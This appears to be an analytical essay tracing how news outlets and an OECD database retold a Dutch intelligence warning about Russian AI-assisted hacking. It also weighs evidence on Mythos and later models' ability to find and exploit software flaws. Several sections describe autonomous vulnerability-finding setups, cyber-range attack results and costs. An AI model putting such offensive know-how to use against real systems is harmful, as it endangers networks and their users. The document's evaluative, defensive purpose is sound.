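
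The most serious objection is that no link was reported, and later evidence mostly strengthened this objection. In June, SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) summarised findings by Google's threat researchers that Russian groups were making extensive use of tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to develop malware, set up infrastructure and write lures. Nasz Dziennik's *Holandia / służby specjalne* (2026) reported the Dutch statement of September, which made the general point that attackers don't need the most advanced models because easily available ones are enough. If that is right, the Mythos paragraph directed readers' attention to the wrong kind of model. People who thought the danger lay in a restricted system might have felt too safe while it stayed restricted.

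A later finding partly supports linking the two concerns. Kitson (2026) reports in *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* that the Russian espionage group Anthropic exposed in September had used Claude since December 2025. So Russian hackers were already using Anthropic's ordinary models when Politico's article appeared, though the public did not know it. This shows that it was reasonable in April to worry about Russia and Anthropic's technology, but not that Russia had access to Mythos or was close to getting it.

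Other outlets reported the Dutch warning without mentioning Mythos. The Dutch news agency ANP, in Welingelichte Kringen's *AIVD*, reported the services' claim about Russia and AI two days later. UNITED24 Media added planned German security laws and an attack on a small Polish hydropower plant, neither of which it connected with AI. News reports often combine subjects like this, and so do officials. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026) covers a speech in December in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, raised both subjects.

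More useful context was available, though. Two weeks before the article, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft had reported that APT28 was breaking into small office routers to capture logins, affecting more than 200 organisations. CERT-EU's summary of the case doesn't mention AI. The break-ins were a documented Russian operation, and readers could have responded by checking their own routers.

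On balance, Mythos belonged in the article as background, because it was a major reason the security world was worried and because AI's effect on hacking can be treated as one subject as well as several. But the article needed another sentence saying that the MIVD had not mentioned Mythos and that nobody had reported Russian hackers using it. That would have added about twenty words without weakening the warning about Russia. None of the three retellings includes such a sentence.

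## How other outlets and an OECD database retold it

Outlets in at least seven countries retold the Dutch warning, several of them from Politico's article rather than the MIVD's report. Searches found 16 items besides Politico's article and the Dutch press reports mentioned earlier, and at least seven of the 16 mention Mythos. This count is incomplete. The searches found no German or French version, for instance, and it would be surprising if none existed. Seven out of 16 is therefore a poor guide to how often the press as a whole linked the warning to Mythos.

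Four of the seven are news articles that credit Politico: Adevărul's, LB.ua's, Infobae's first, and a second Ukrainian one, iPress.ua's *Politico*. OKDiario cites the MIVD and Anthropic instead. The other two come from databases. One is the machine-written page by Rankiteo, which rates companies' security risks. The other, *Russian AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate Against Europe*, is in the AI incidents monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

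The remaining nine items cover the Dutch report without mentioning Mythos. Five are mainly about Russia and AI: an article by UNITED24 Media; one in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul; Cybersecurity Italia's *AI, l'intelligence olandese*; a short item in the American religious magazine The Trumpet, *AI-fueled Russian cyberattacks stir fear in Europe*; and *هولندا تتهم روسيا باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي لتنفيذ هجمات إلكترونية*, from Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, an Arabic-language outlet in London. Infobae's second article and RTVI's Russian-language *Россия у ворот Европы* mention AI in passing. Two items do not mention AI: *Rosja przygotowuje się do ewentualnego konfliktu z NATO. Podano optymistyczny wariant*, from the Polish outlet Wprost, and *Killing, Spying, Poisoning* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine.

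Every item that reports on Russian hackers and AI credits the basic claim to the MIVD. The table shows where the items differ. A dash means the date is unknown or the claim is absent.

| Item | Country | April 2026 | Source credited | Mythos | Who is credited with "hours to seconds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adevărul | Romania | – | Politico | Yes, experts' worry | Nobody |
| Infobae, first article | Argentina | 21 | Politico | Yes, experts' worry | The MIVD |
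| LB.ua | Ukraine | 21 | Politico | Yes, experts' worry | Unclear, apparently the MIVD |
| iPress.ua | Ukraine | – | Politico | Yes, experts' worry | The MIVD |
| OKDiario | Spain | – | MIVD, Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic's claim | – |
| Rankiteo | – | 21, probably | Politico | Yes, experts' worry | Nobody |
| OECD | International | – | An unnamed article | Yes, nobody's in particular | – |
| UNITED24 Media | Ukraine | – | MIVD | No | – |
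| Al-Araby Al-Jadeed | UK, in Arabic | 22 | MIVD | No | Nobody |
| Cybersecurity Italia | Italy | By 23 | MIVD | No | – |
| Jurnalul | Romania | – | MIVD | No | – |
| The Trumpet | United States | – | MIVD | No | – |
| RTVI | In Russian | – | MIVD | No | – |
| Infobae, second article | Argentina | 24 | AIVD, MIVD | No | – |
| Wprost | Poland | By 23 | MIVD | No, nor AI | – |
| Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine | Ukraine | 23 | MIVD | No, nor AI | – |

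### Claims that the MIVD did not make

The MIVD's statement on automation changed little in translation. Adevărul, Infobae, UNITED24 Media and Al-Araby Al-Jadeed all quote it with its three hedges intact, in Romanian, Spanish, English and Arabic. Most of the distortion began when writers paraphrased it.

LB.ua made the biggest change, reporting that Russia's adoption of AI had become the main factor in the growing threat and crediting this to Politico. The MIVD had given automation as one reason for the high pace, and AI as one means of automating. Adevărul and Infobae used the same Politico article and have nothing similar, so the change probably happened at LB.ua. LB.ua then reports that AI lets the hackers automate their work "partly", but it omits the MIVD's qualification that automation was one reason among others for the pace.

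After its paragraph on Mythos, LB.ua adds that automation makes it possible to find weak points in networks instantly, but it doesn't say whether it means Mythos, Russian hackers or AI in general. The article closes by noting that in 2024 the British minister Pat McFadden told a NATO conference in London that Russia and other adversaries were trying to use AI to strengthen attacks on British infrastructure. Officials were evidently worried about Russia's use of AI well before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos.

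The line about hours of work shrinking to seconds appears in six of the items. Adevărul, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed and Rankiteo give no source for it. LB.ua puts it right after a sentence credited to Dutch intelligence, so most readers will attribute both to the MIVD. iPress.ua explicitly names the Dutch document as the source for the claim that AI cuts the time needed to prepare an attack from hours to seconds, and Infobae's first article does much the same. The MIVD gave no figure of any kind, although the line sounds like a measurement. Cutting a task from two hours to two seconds, for example, would make hackers 3,600 times faster at it.

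Infobae also puts quotation marks around a sentence to the effect that AI lets hackers attack faster and on a larger scale than traditional methods do. Adevărul prints the same sentence as ordinary text. Infobae attributes it to "the report" that Politico circulated. That could mean Politico's own article, but readers will probably take it to mean the MIVD's document, which the previous paragraph discusses. The MIVD's passage on Russian hackers contains no such sentence.

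The same article makes a smaller change that bears more directly on Mythos. In Adevărul, experts fear that malicious actors could use the model to break into critical IT systems in general. In Infobae, those systems are European. Infobae also writes that the growth of Russian capabilities "coincides" with the development of models like Mythos, though it does not claim that Russia will use the model. But because the article is about Russia attacking Europe, describing the systems as European makes it easier for readers to reach the conclusion that Politico left them to draw.

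iPress.ua went the other way and made the worry more general. It writes that "such systems" might outdo people at finding vulnerabilities, which is close to Anthropic's own forecast that other models would catch up. Unfortunately it generalises the next sentence too, and tells readers that only selected companies and organisations have access to such technologies. That was true of Mythos. It was not true of AI that finds flaws in general, since CERT-EU had built its own flaw-finding system with models that anyone could use.

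Cybersecurity Italia presents a journalist's summary as a quotation from the MIVD. It quotes the service as writing that Russia uses AI to multiply its attacks on Europe and that the threat will grow. The quotation closely matches Politico's opening line, as Adevărul renders it, but Cybersecurity Italia doesn't mention Politico. It then quotes the MIVD's actual sentence on automation and stops just before the words about AI, so its readers never see what the service wrote about AI.

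Cybersecurity Italia repeats Politico's remark about a tense moment for cybersecurity, again in quotation marks. Politico was referring to Mythos, but the Italian article goes on to discuss the rivalry between the great powers, so that rivalry appears to be the cause of the tension.

Jurnalul says the MIVD found that hackers under Russian state control no longer rely only on operations they prepare by hand and are trying to automate attacks. It also describes programs that look for weak points and try to exploit them without constant human intervention, and says AI can quickly test thousands of ways into a system. The MIVD wrote none of this, and it did not describe all the groups as state-controlled.

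Jurnalul describes Russian hackers as already doing something close to what the experts in Politico's article feared from Mythos. It merges the state-level claim with the model-level one without naming a model. The description was roughly right for at least one group, the Russian spies that Anthropic exposed in September, but Jurnalul could not have known that, and neither the MIVD's report nor anything else it cites was evidence for it. Jurnalul writes that analyses quoted by Reuters and statements by the Council of the European Union confirm the Dutch warning. By its own account, these show that attacks by Russian groups have become more frequent, which does not establish that AI is behind them.

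Many outlets also repeated the forecast that the threat will grow. Adevărul, iPress.ua, Cybersecurity Italia, UNITED24 Media and Al-Araby Al-Jadeed credit it to the MIVD, which had not predicted any rise in Russian attacks with AI. Infobae's second article repeats it without a source. Four of these six items don't mention Mythos, so articles that left out the model also departed from what the MIVD had written.

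### Mythos as a separate trend

OKDiario handles the Dutch warning and Mythos better than the outlets that followed Politico. It covers Mythos in a separate section after the Dutch material, introducing it as "another trend", and tells readers where to find the MIVD's report and Anthropic's announcement. It is also the only one of the articles to explain what automating an attack means in practice, and it warns readers not to imagine an attack that runs by itself at the push of a button.

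OKDiario's headline is much less careful than its article. The headline describes an AI as Putin's new weapon and raises the prospect of paralysed infrastructure. In the article, OKDiario correctly reports that many of the Russian operations are for spying, and that the MIVD warned of investment in sabotage at a later stage. It suggests that this preparation might mean keeping quiet access to a network or mapping it for later use.

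OKDiario makes two other mistakes. It says AI sharpens the deception used against Signal and WhatsApp users, although the Dutch services had not linked that campaign to AI. It also puts a paragraph on the danger of "that capability" spreading, which clearly belongs with Mythos, under the heading on EU sanctions, directly after two organisations that spread Russian propaganda. Someone reading quickly could think the danger was propaganda.

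### Articles that left Mythos out

Several outlets gave the Dutch warning other context. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed recalled that a week earlier Sweden's civil defence minister, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, had accused hackers linked to the Russian services of trying to break into a Swedish heating plant in early 2025. It also mentioned that Russian hackers briefly took control of a Norwegian dam the same year and opened its gates, releasing millions of gallons of water. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports no use of AI in either case, so the incidents support the MIVD's description of Russia but not its sentence about AI. They are still more relevant to the warning than Mythos, because Russian hackers reportedly carried them out and none was known to have access to the model.

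RTVI covered the MIVD's whole section on Russia, from the war in Ukraine to drones and space technology, and gave AI's role in cyberattacks a couple of sentences. It repeats that the automation is partial, but singles AI out as especially important and adds that it lets the hackers strike on a larger scale, whereas the MIVD had written only about pace. RTVI also mentions the MIVD's comments on AI's possible effect on decisions about nuclear weapons. None of the articles that follow Politico mentions this, though a reader might reasonably find it more alarming than the cyberattacks.

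The Trumpet reduced the story to a few lines. It kept the word "partially" but opened with "mass cyberattacks", a phrase the MIVD did not use about Russia and AI. It then added its own prediction that Europe would build up hacking forces and use them for more than defence.

Wprost and the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine covered the same Dutch report without mentioning AI. The Ukrainian service had an obvious interest in Russian hacking and listed cyberattacks first among Russian methods, so it might have left AI out because it thought the point minor. But its text is a short, openly partisan summary, so I would not read much into the omission.

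Wprost's choice of material gives a better clue to where it got the story. Like Cybersecurity Italia, it quotes the MIVD's director, Peter Reesink, on how the United States and Russia each see the European Union. The quote is not in Reesink's foreword to the report, so it probably comes from the MIVD's announcement. The Dutch article in Blik op nieuws drew on that announcement too, and it also has nothing on AI. This suggests that the AI warning became news mainly through Politico. Journalists who started from the MIVD's announcement wrote about the great powers, the war and China.

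Wprost also reports the MIVD's forecast of more Chinese campaigns to exploit vulnerabilities. This forecast is the part of the Dutch report closest to the fear about Mythos, because it concerns states looking for ways into computer systems. The articles that did mention Mythos left the forecast out.

### A warning filed as an attack

Rankiteo used software to turn the news story into a database record. Its summary moves from the MIVD's warning to the statement that "the concern centers on" advanced AI tools like Mythos. This wrongly makes Mythos the main concern of the Dutch warning, whereas Politico had placed the two concerns side by side.

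The record underneath is worse. The software that filled it in classified the event as a "Cyber Attack" with a severity of 85. It listed the European Commission and the Bulgarian government as the victims, Russian state-sponsored operatives as the attackers, and "AI-powered vulnerability exploitation", phishing, deepfakes and cloned voices as the methods. For Bulgaria, it entered "Potential voters in parliamentary elections" as the number of customers affected.

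No such attack took place. The software combined the MIVD's remark about pace, the experts' fear of Mythos and two recent incidents that Politico had mentioned as background into one event. The record's identification number appears to contain a time stamp for 18:27 UTC on 21 April, which would mean the software created the record the same day the MIVD published its report. Few people are likely to have read the page, but its information could pass into risk scores or other databases, where nobody would see the article it came from.

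### The OECD's entry

The OECD's monitor is a more serious project, and researchers and officials have more reason to trust it. An AI model works from news coverage to write a summary of the event and a reason for classifying it as an incident, a hazard or "complementary information" (background). The OECD marks both texts as AI-generated and asks people not to report the monitor's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. The monitor's account is therefore not an OECD finding that Russia is attacking Europe with AI.

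The OECD's 2024 definitions describe an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet. For example, it would be a hazard if hackers had an AI model that could shut down a hospital's computers, and it would become an incident if they used the model to do so.

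The OECD's monitor labels the Dutch story an incident. According to its summary, Russia is "increasingly" using AI to automate and speed up attacks, Mythos raises concerns about the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and attacks have already affected critical infrastructure across Europe.

The threat the MIVD describes easily meets the definition of a hazard. State-backed hackers who can automate attacks with AI could plausibly disrupt infrastructure or steal private data, and the word "circumstance" is broad enough to cover an ongoing capability like this.

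For the case to count as an incident, the text would have to link AI to harm that had occurred. The MIVD described harm, such as the theft of police contact details, but did not link AI to any of it. Its sentence on AI is about what Russian hackers can do.

There is still a reasonable argument for the incident label. If Russian hackers use AI regularly, some of their harmful attacks have very probably involved it. Suppose they carried out 100 harmful attacks in a year, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of involving AI. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. These figures are made up, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. The definition also counts harm that AI leads to only indirectly.

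I don't think this is enough. AI can be involved in an attack without affecting the harm, as may have happened with the LAMEHUG malware. An incident inferred this way also has no date, victim or known damage. A database can list it, but nobody can investigate it, check it against another report or notice that it has been counted twice.

This argument doesn't appear in the AI-written reason for the label anyway. The reason given is that the attacks "are causing or have the potential to cause" disruption and harm. Potential to cause harm is the test for a hazard, so that statement would be true whichever label was right. The listed harms include greater speed and scale and the creation of convincing phishing messages. These are means of doing harm, since a phishing message harms nobody if everyone deletes it.

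It also calls AI's role "direct and pivotal", which is even stronger than LB.ua's "main factor" and hard to reconcile with a Dutch sentence that limits that role three times. It then treats Mythos's abilities and the limits on access to it as further support for "ongoing or imminent harm". Nobody had reported that Russian hackers were using Mythos, and restricting a model is normally meant to prevent harm. The worry about Mythos concerned the future, so it is at most a reason to record a separate hazard.

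The summary says that AI-assisted attacks had already hit infrastructure across Europe, but none of the articles that credit Politico reports this. Adevărul mentions critical infrastructure only in the experts' warning about what malicious actors might do if Mythos became widely available. The model that wrote the summary may have turned this possibility into a past event, or it may have used an article that had already done so. The stated reason refers only to "the article", without naming it, and gives no sign that anyone compared the story with the MIVD's report.

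The Russian espionage that Anthropic exposed in September would fit the incident label well, since the company documented both the use of AI and the thefts. That operation had begun before April, so an incident roughly like the one in the OECD's entry was probably under way when the MIVD published its report. But the story that the monitor classified contained no evidence of it.

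## Whether Mythos was better than humans at finding and exploiting flaws

The articles that followed Politico said Mythos might outdo humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, but left out Anthropic's exception for the most skilled people. Their "might" was more cautious than Anthropic's wording, because it left open that people are still better. They also applied the claim to Mythos, whereas Anthropic had made it about AI models, with Mythos as its main evidence.

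Both versions leave out which task and which humans are being compared. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and taking over a whole company network are different jobs, and few people are excellent at all three. The humans could be office workers, professional penetration testers (whom companies pay to attack their systems) or the small number of specialists who find unknown flaws in web browsers for a living. Time and money matter too. If an expert needs a month to find a flaw and a model finds it overnight for the price of a restaurant meal, the model has a large advantage, even though the expert would eventually have found it too.

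### What Anthropic reported in April

On the day of the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access, gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it work alone. It could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy of Mythos then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

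They chose mostly open-source programs that specialists had audited for years, so the easy flaws were gone. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. In FFmpeg, which many video services rely on, Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated tests had missed, though Anthropic thinks it would be hard to exploit. The most serious published example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. With no human help after the first request, Mythos found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server running a particular file-sharing service. An outside company had got the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

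The searches were cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic's clearest comparison of Mythos with earlier models tested how well they wrote exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and it turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws in the next version, so the experiment measured skill at writing exploits, not at finding flaws.

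A second test started from about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and another earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten targets, all with the latest fixes installed.

Anthropic also reported failures. Mythos scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. It did better at attacks from inside a machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws into an exploit that gives an ordinary user complete control of the computer.

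Only two of the findings compare Mythos with people even somewhat directly. Expert penetration testers said that some exploits Mythos wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. This is an estimate, since nobody tested them against the model, but it is decent evidence that Mythos was much faster than competent professionals at some tasks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They could not have done this themselves, so for people like them it makes no difference whether a few specialists are still better than the model.

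Many of the flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't, and a standard tool can confirm that such an error is real. No tool is as reliable for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. Anthropic therefore also paid outside contractors to review reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98 per cent.

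From these results, Anthropic estimated that Mythos had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of slightly less severe ones. The estimate is less certain than the percentages make it look, because the company sent its contractors the most severe flaws first, so the 198 reports were probably not a random sample. Software makers had also fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them, and outsiders could check very little in April.

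### The British test in April

The first detailed outside test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how the model did on a simulated company network named The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated this would take a person about 20 hours.

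Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI also tested it on separate hacking puzzles, and it solved 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

A professional who could do the job in 20 hours would presumably succeed most of the time, so Mythos was less reliable than such a person. But an attacker needs only one success and can run the model again after a failure. A company with a good security team might well stop the attacker after the first failed attempt, but The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself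 once it had been given access, but said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

Mythos failed on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office systems and never reached the industrial equipment. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using this newer version since 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the abilities of the model that the April articles were about.

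AISI's work also shows how hard it is to measure a model against the best humans. AISI estimated how long an expert would need for each puzzle, using timings of real experts for a little over a third of them and expert judgement for the rest. Only six puzzles had estimates of eight hours or more, and few of the human timings were for those. Mythos solved all six every time. With no harder puzzles in the set, AISI could not use it to distinguish a model slightly better than a good professional from one better than anybody.

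### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its main conclusion was that whether Mythos was better than humans has one answer for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, though the April phrase combined the two.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models equal, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI results that suggested the same. Epoch AI thinks they appeared equal because several comparisons used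 the early version of Mythos and many of the tests had become too easy to separate the two.

Epoch AI could not tell how much of the progress in finding flaws was due to Mythos. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations made public. The number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, or about 3.6 times as many. A much better model could explain the rise, but companies were also searching far more than before, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use. A company that checks 360 files a month instead of 100 will find about 3.6 times as many flaws with no improvement in skill. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget and code, and Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to show a difference.

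Anthropic's own account fits this reading fairly well. Carlini and colleagues mention that Opus 4.6 had already found 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described that model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that their biggest worry about Mythos had been its ability to turn flaws into exploits and join these into complete attacks.

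Skill at writing exploits is also useful against flaws that are already public. Anthropic gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. Mythos picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Like the speed of the Chinese hackers in the MIVD's report, this skill leaves defenders less time to install a fix. The best-supported part of the claim about Mythos is therefore partly about speed, which was also the MIVD's subject. The April articles emphasized a model that breaks into systems in ways people can't, and missed this connection.

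### What software makers found

Epoch AI also collected reports from organisations that had used Mythos on their own software. Mozilla thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, although it did not uncover any entirely new kind of flaw. The network company Cloudflare found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit, which helped the company decide which ones to fix. AWS said Mythos was better than earlier models and had helped strengthen code that was already among the company's best tested.

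Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported the most impressive figure, a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. That would be at least 17 times the usual speed. But the company was describing several advanced models together, including some from OpenAI, so the figure doesn't measure Mythos alone. The company also sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI.

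The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were the least impressed. Curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Of the five flaws Mythos reported, one was real but of low severity, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

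The Mozilla and curl results don't necessarily contradict each other. If earlier tools and careful people have already removed almost every flaw that can be found, even an excellent tool will find little. The curl result suggests that the tools before Mythos were already very good, and it is only weak evidence that Mythos was poor. But it counts against the idea that Mythos could find flaws everybody else had missed in any program.

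Mythos did seem to help with the work that comes after finding a suspected flaw. Because it can often write an exploit, it can check whether the flaw is real before a person has to look at it. Cloudflare noticed few false alarms, and so did curl's maintainers, despite the four out of five. Epoch AI thinks this could make a practical difference, since human time often limits how many reports an organisation can deal with.

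### Could small models find the same flaws?

The best-known objection to Anthropic's claim came from AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes giving the flaws from Anthropic's announcement to small, cheap models that anyone can download. The models recovered much of the same analysis as Mythos. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main results. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

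The test was much easier than the task Mythos had done, because AISLE first isolated the relevant code. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared this to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. Another with the same concern pointed out that the models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 cases, although they caught the real flaw in 18 out of 18.

That false-alarm rate would severely hamper a real search. Suppose a program has 1,000 sections of code and 2 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that flags both flawed sections and two thirds of the sound ones will raise about 667 alarms, about 665 of them false, and someone will have to check them all. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate one tenth as high would produce more than 30 false alarms for each real flaw.

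AISLE reasonably answers part of this by arguing that the surrounding system, which chooses the code, checks the results and discards false alarms, matters more than the model. Anthropic used such a system as well. Each copy of Mythos started from a single file, and a separate copy filtered the reports, so Mythos didn't search the whole codebase at once either. But Mythos chose the promising files itself and could look at the rest of the program, whereas AISLE's models got a piece of code that people already knew was faulty.

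The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes Fort's argument for cheap models, that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This is plausible if checking takes little effort. It would also help defenders, who can search all their own code. In June the security specialist Venables made a similar point in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), saying that companies that could not get Mythos had found plenty of vulnerabilities by running ordinary models on their code.

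AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is exceptional. The evidence on finding flaws favours AISLE more than Anthropic's announcement would suggest, though AISLE's test proves less than its headline results imply. AISLE hardly disputes the claim about exploiting flaws. The Decoder notes that Fort's report, like another on small models, leaves open the possibility that Mythos was better at building exploits that work in practice.

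### A harder network in December

AISI built tougher networks after April, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. The designers had deliberately left a route open in earlier networks but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own.

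Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and several of the protections that a careful company would use. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research area.

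| Published in 2026 | Network | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos, early version | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos, early version | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
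| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $150 an hour (an invented but modest rate), $168 would pay a penetration tester for a little over an hour. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

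The conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't apply to the versions the public uses. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

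A mistake in the set-up helped the models as well. A wrongly configured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models in effect started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in. The runs therefore show what the models can do from inside a network and much less about how they would get there. (Mathur also calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", but that was AISI's description of The Last Ones.)

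Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

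Infosecurity Magazine concludes that the two OpenAI models are far more capable than Mythos at finding ways to attack. AISI did not compare them with Mythos directly, because the only other model in its December report was OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular that asks models to carry out complete attacks in simulated settings, gives the magazine's conclusion some support. Epoch AI lists a success rate of 29 per cent for Mythos, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Since Mythos scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, it would probably have struggled there too, although similar scores on one test don't guarantee similar results on another.

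### The April wording, eight months later

The claim that Mythos surpassed "all but the most skilled humans" was reasonable given the April evidence on writing exploits. Mythos could write exploits in hours that professionals thought would take them weeks, and it far outdid earlier models. The claim was probably also true of finding flaws, but that was less of a change because earlier models were already good at it. The April tests did not support the claim for taking over a network, because Mythos failed more often than it succeeded, even though nobody was defending the network.

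By December the strongest models had overtaken Mythos, and "might outperform humans" understated their ability on many tasks. Very few people could take over a network like Zero Energy by themselves in 15 hours, let alone for $168. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's exception still holds. Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware, where they have to find unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard and none of those it rates as elite. That suggests the most difficult work was still out of reach in September, at least without human help.

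None of these tests gave the best human hackers and a model the same task under the same conditions, so the exception remains a judgement. OpenAI's risk threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't compare models with humans. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has put in this category. OpenAI was judging its own product, as Anthropic had in April, but it tied the label to stronger safeguards before release, which gave it a reason not to apply the label lightly.

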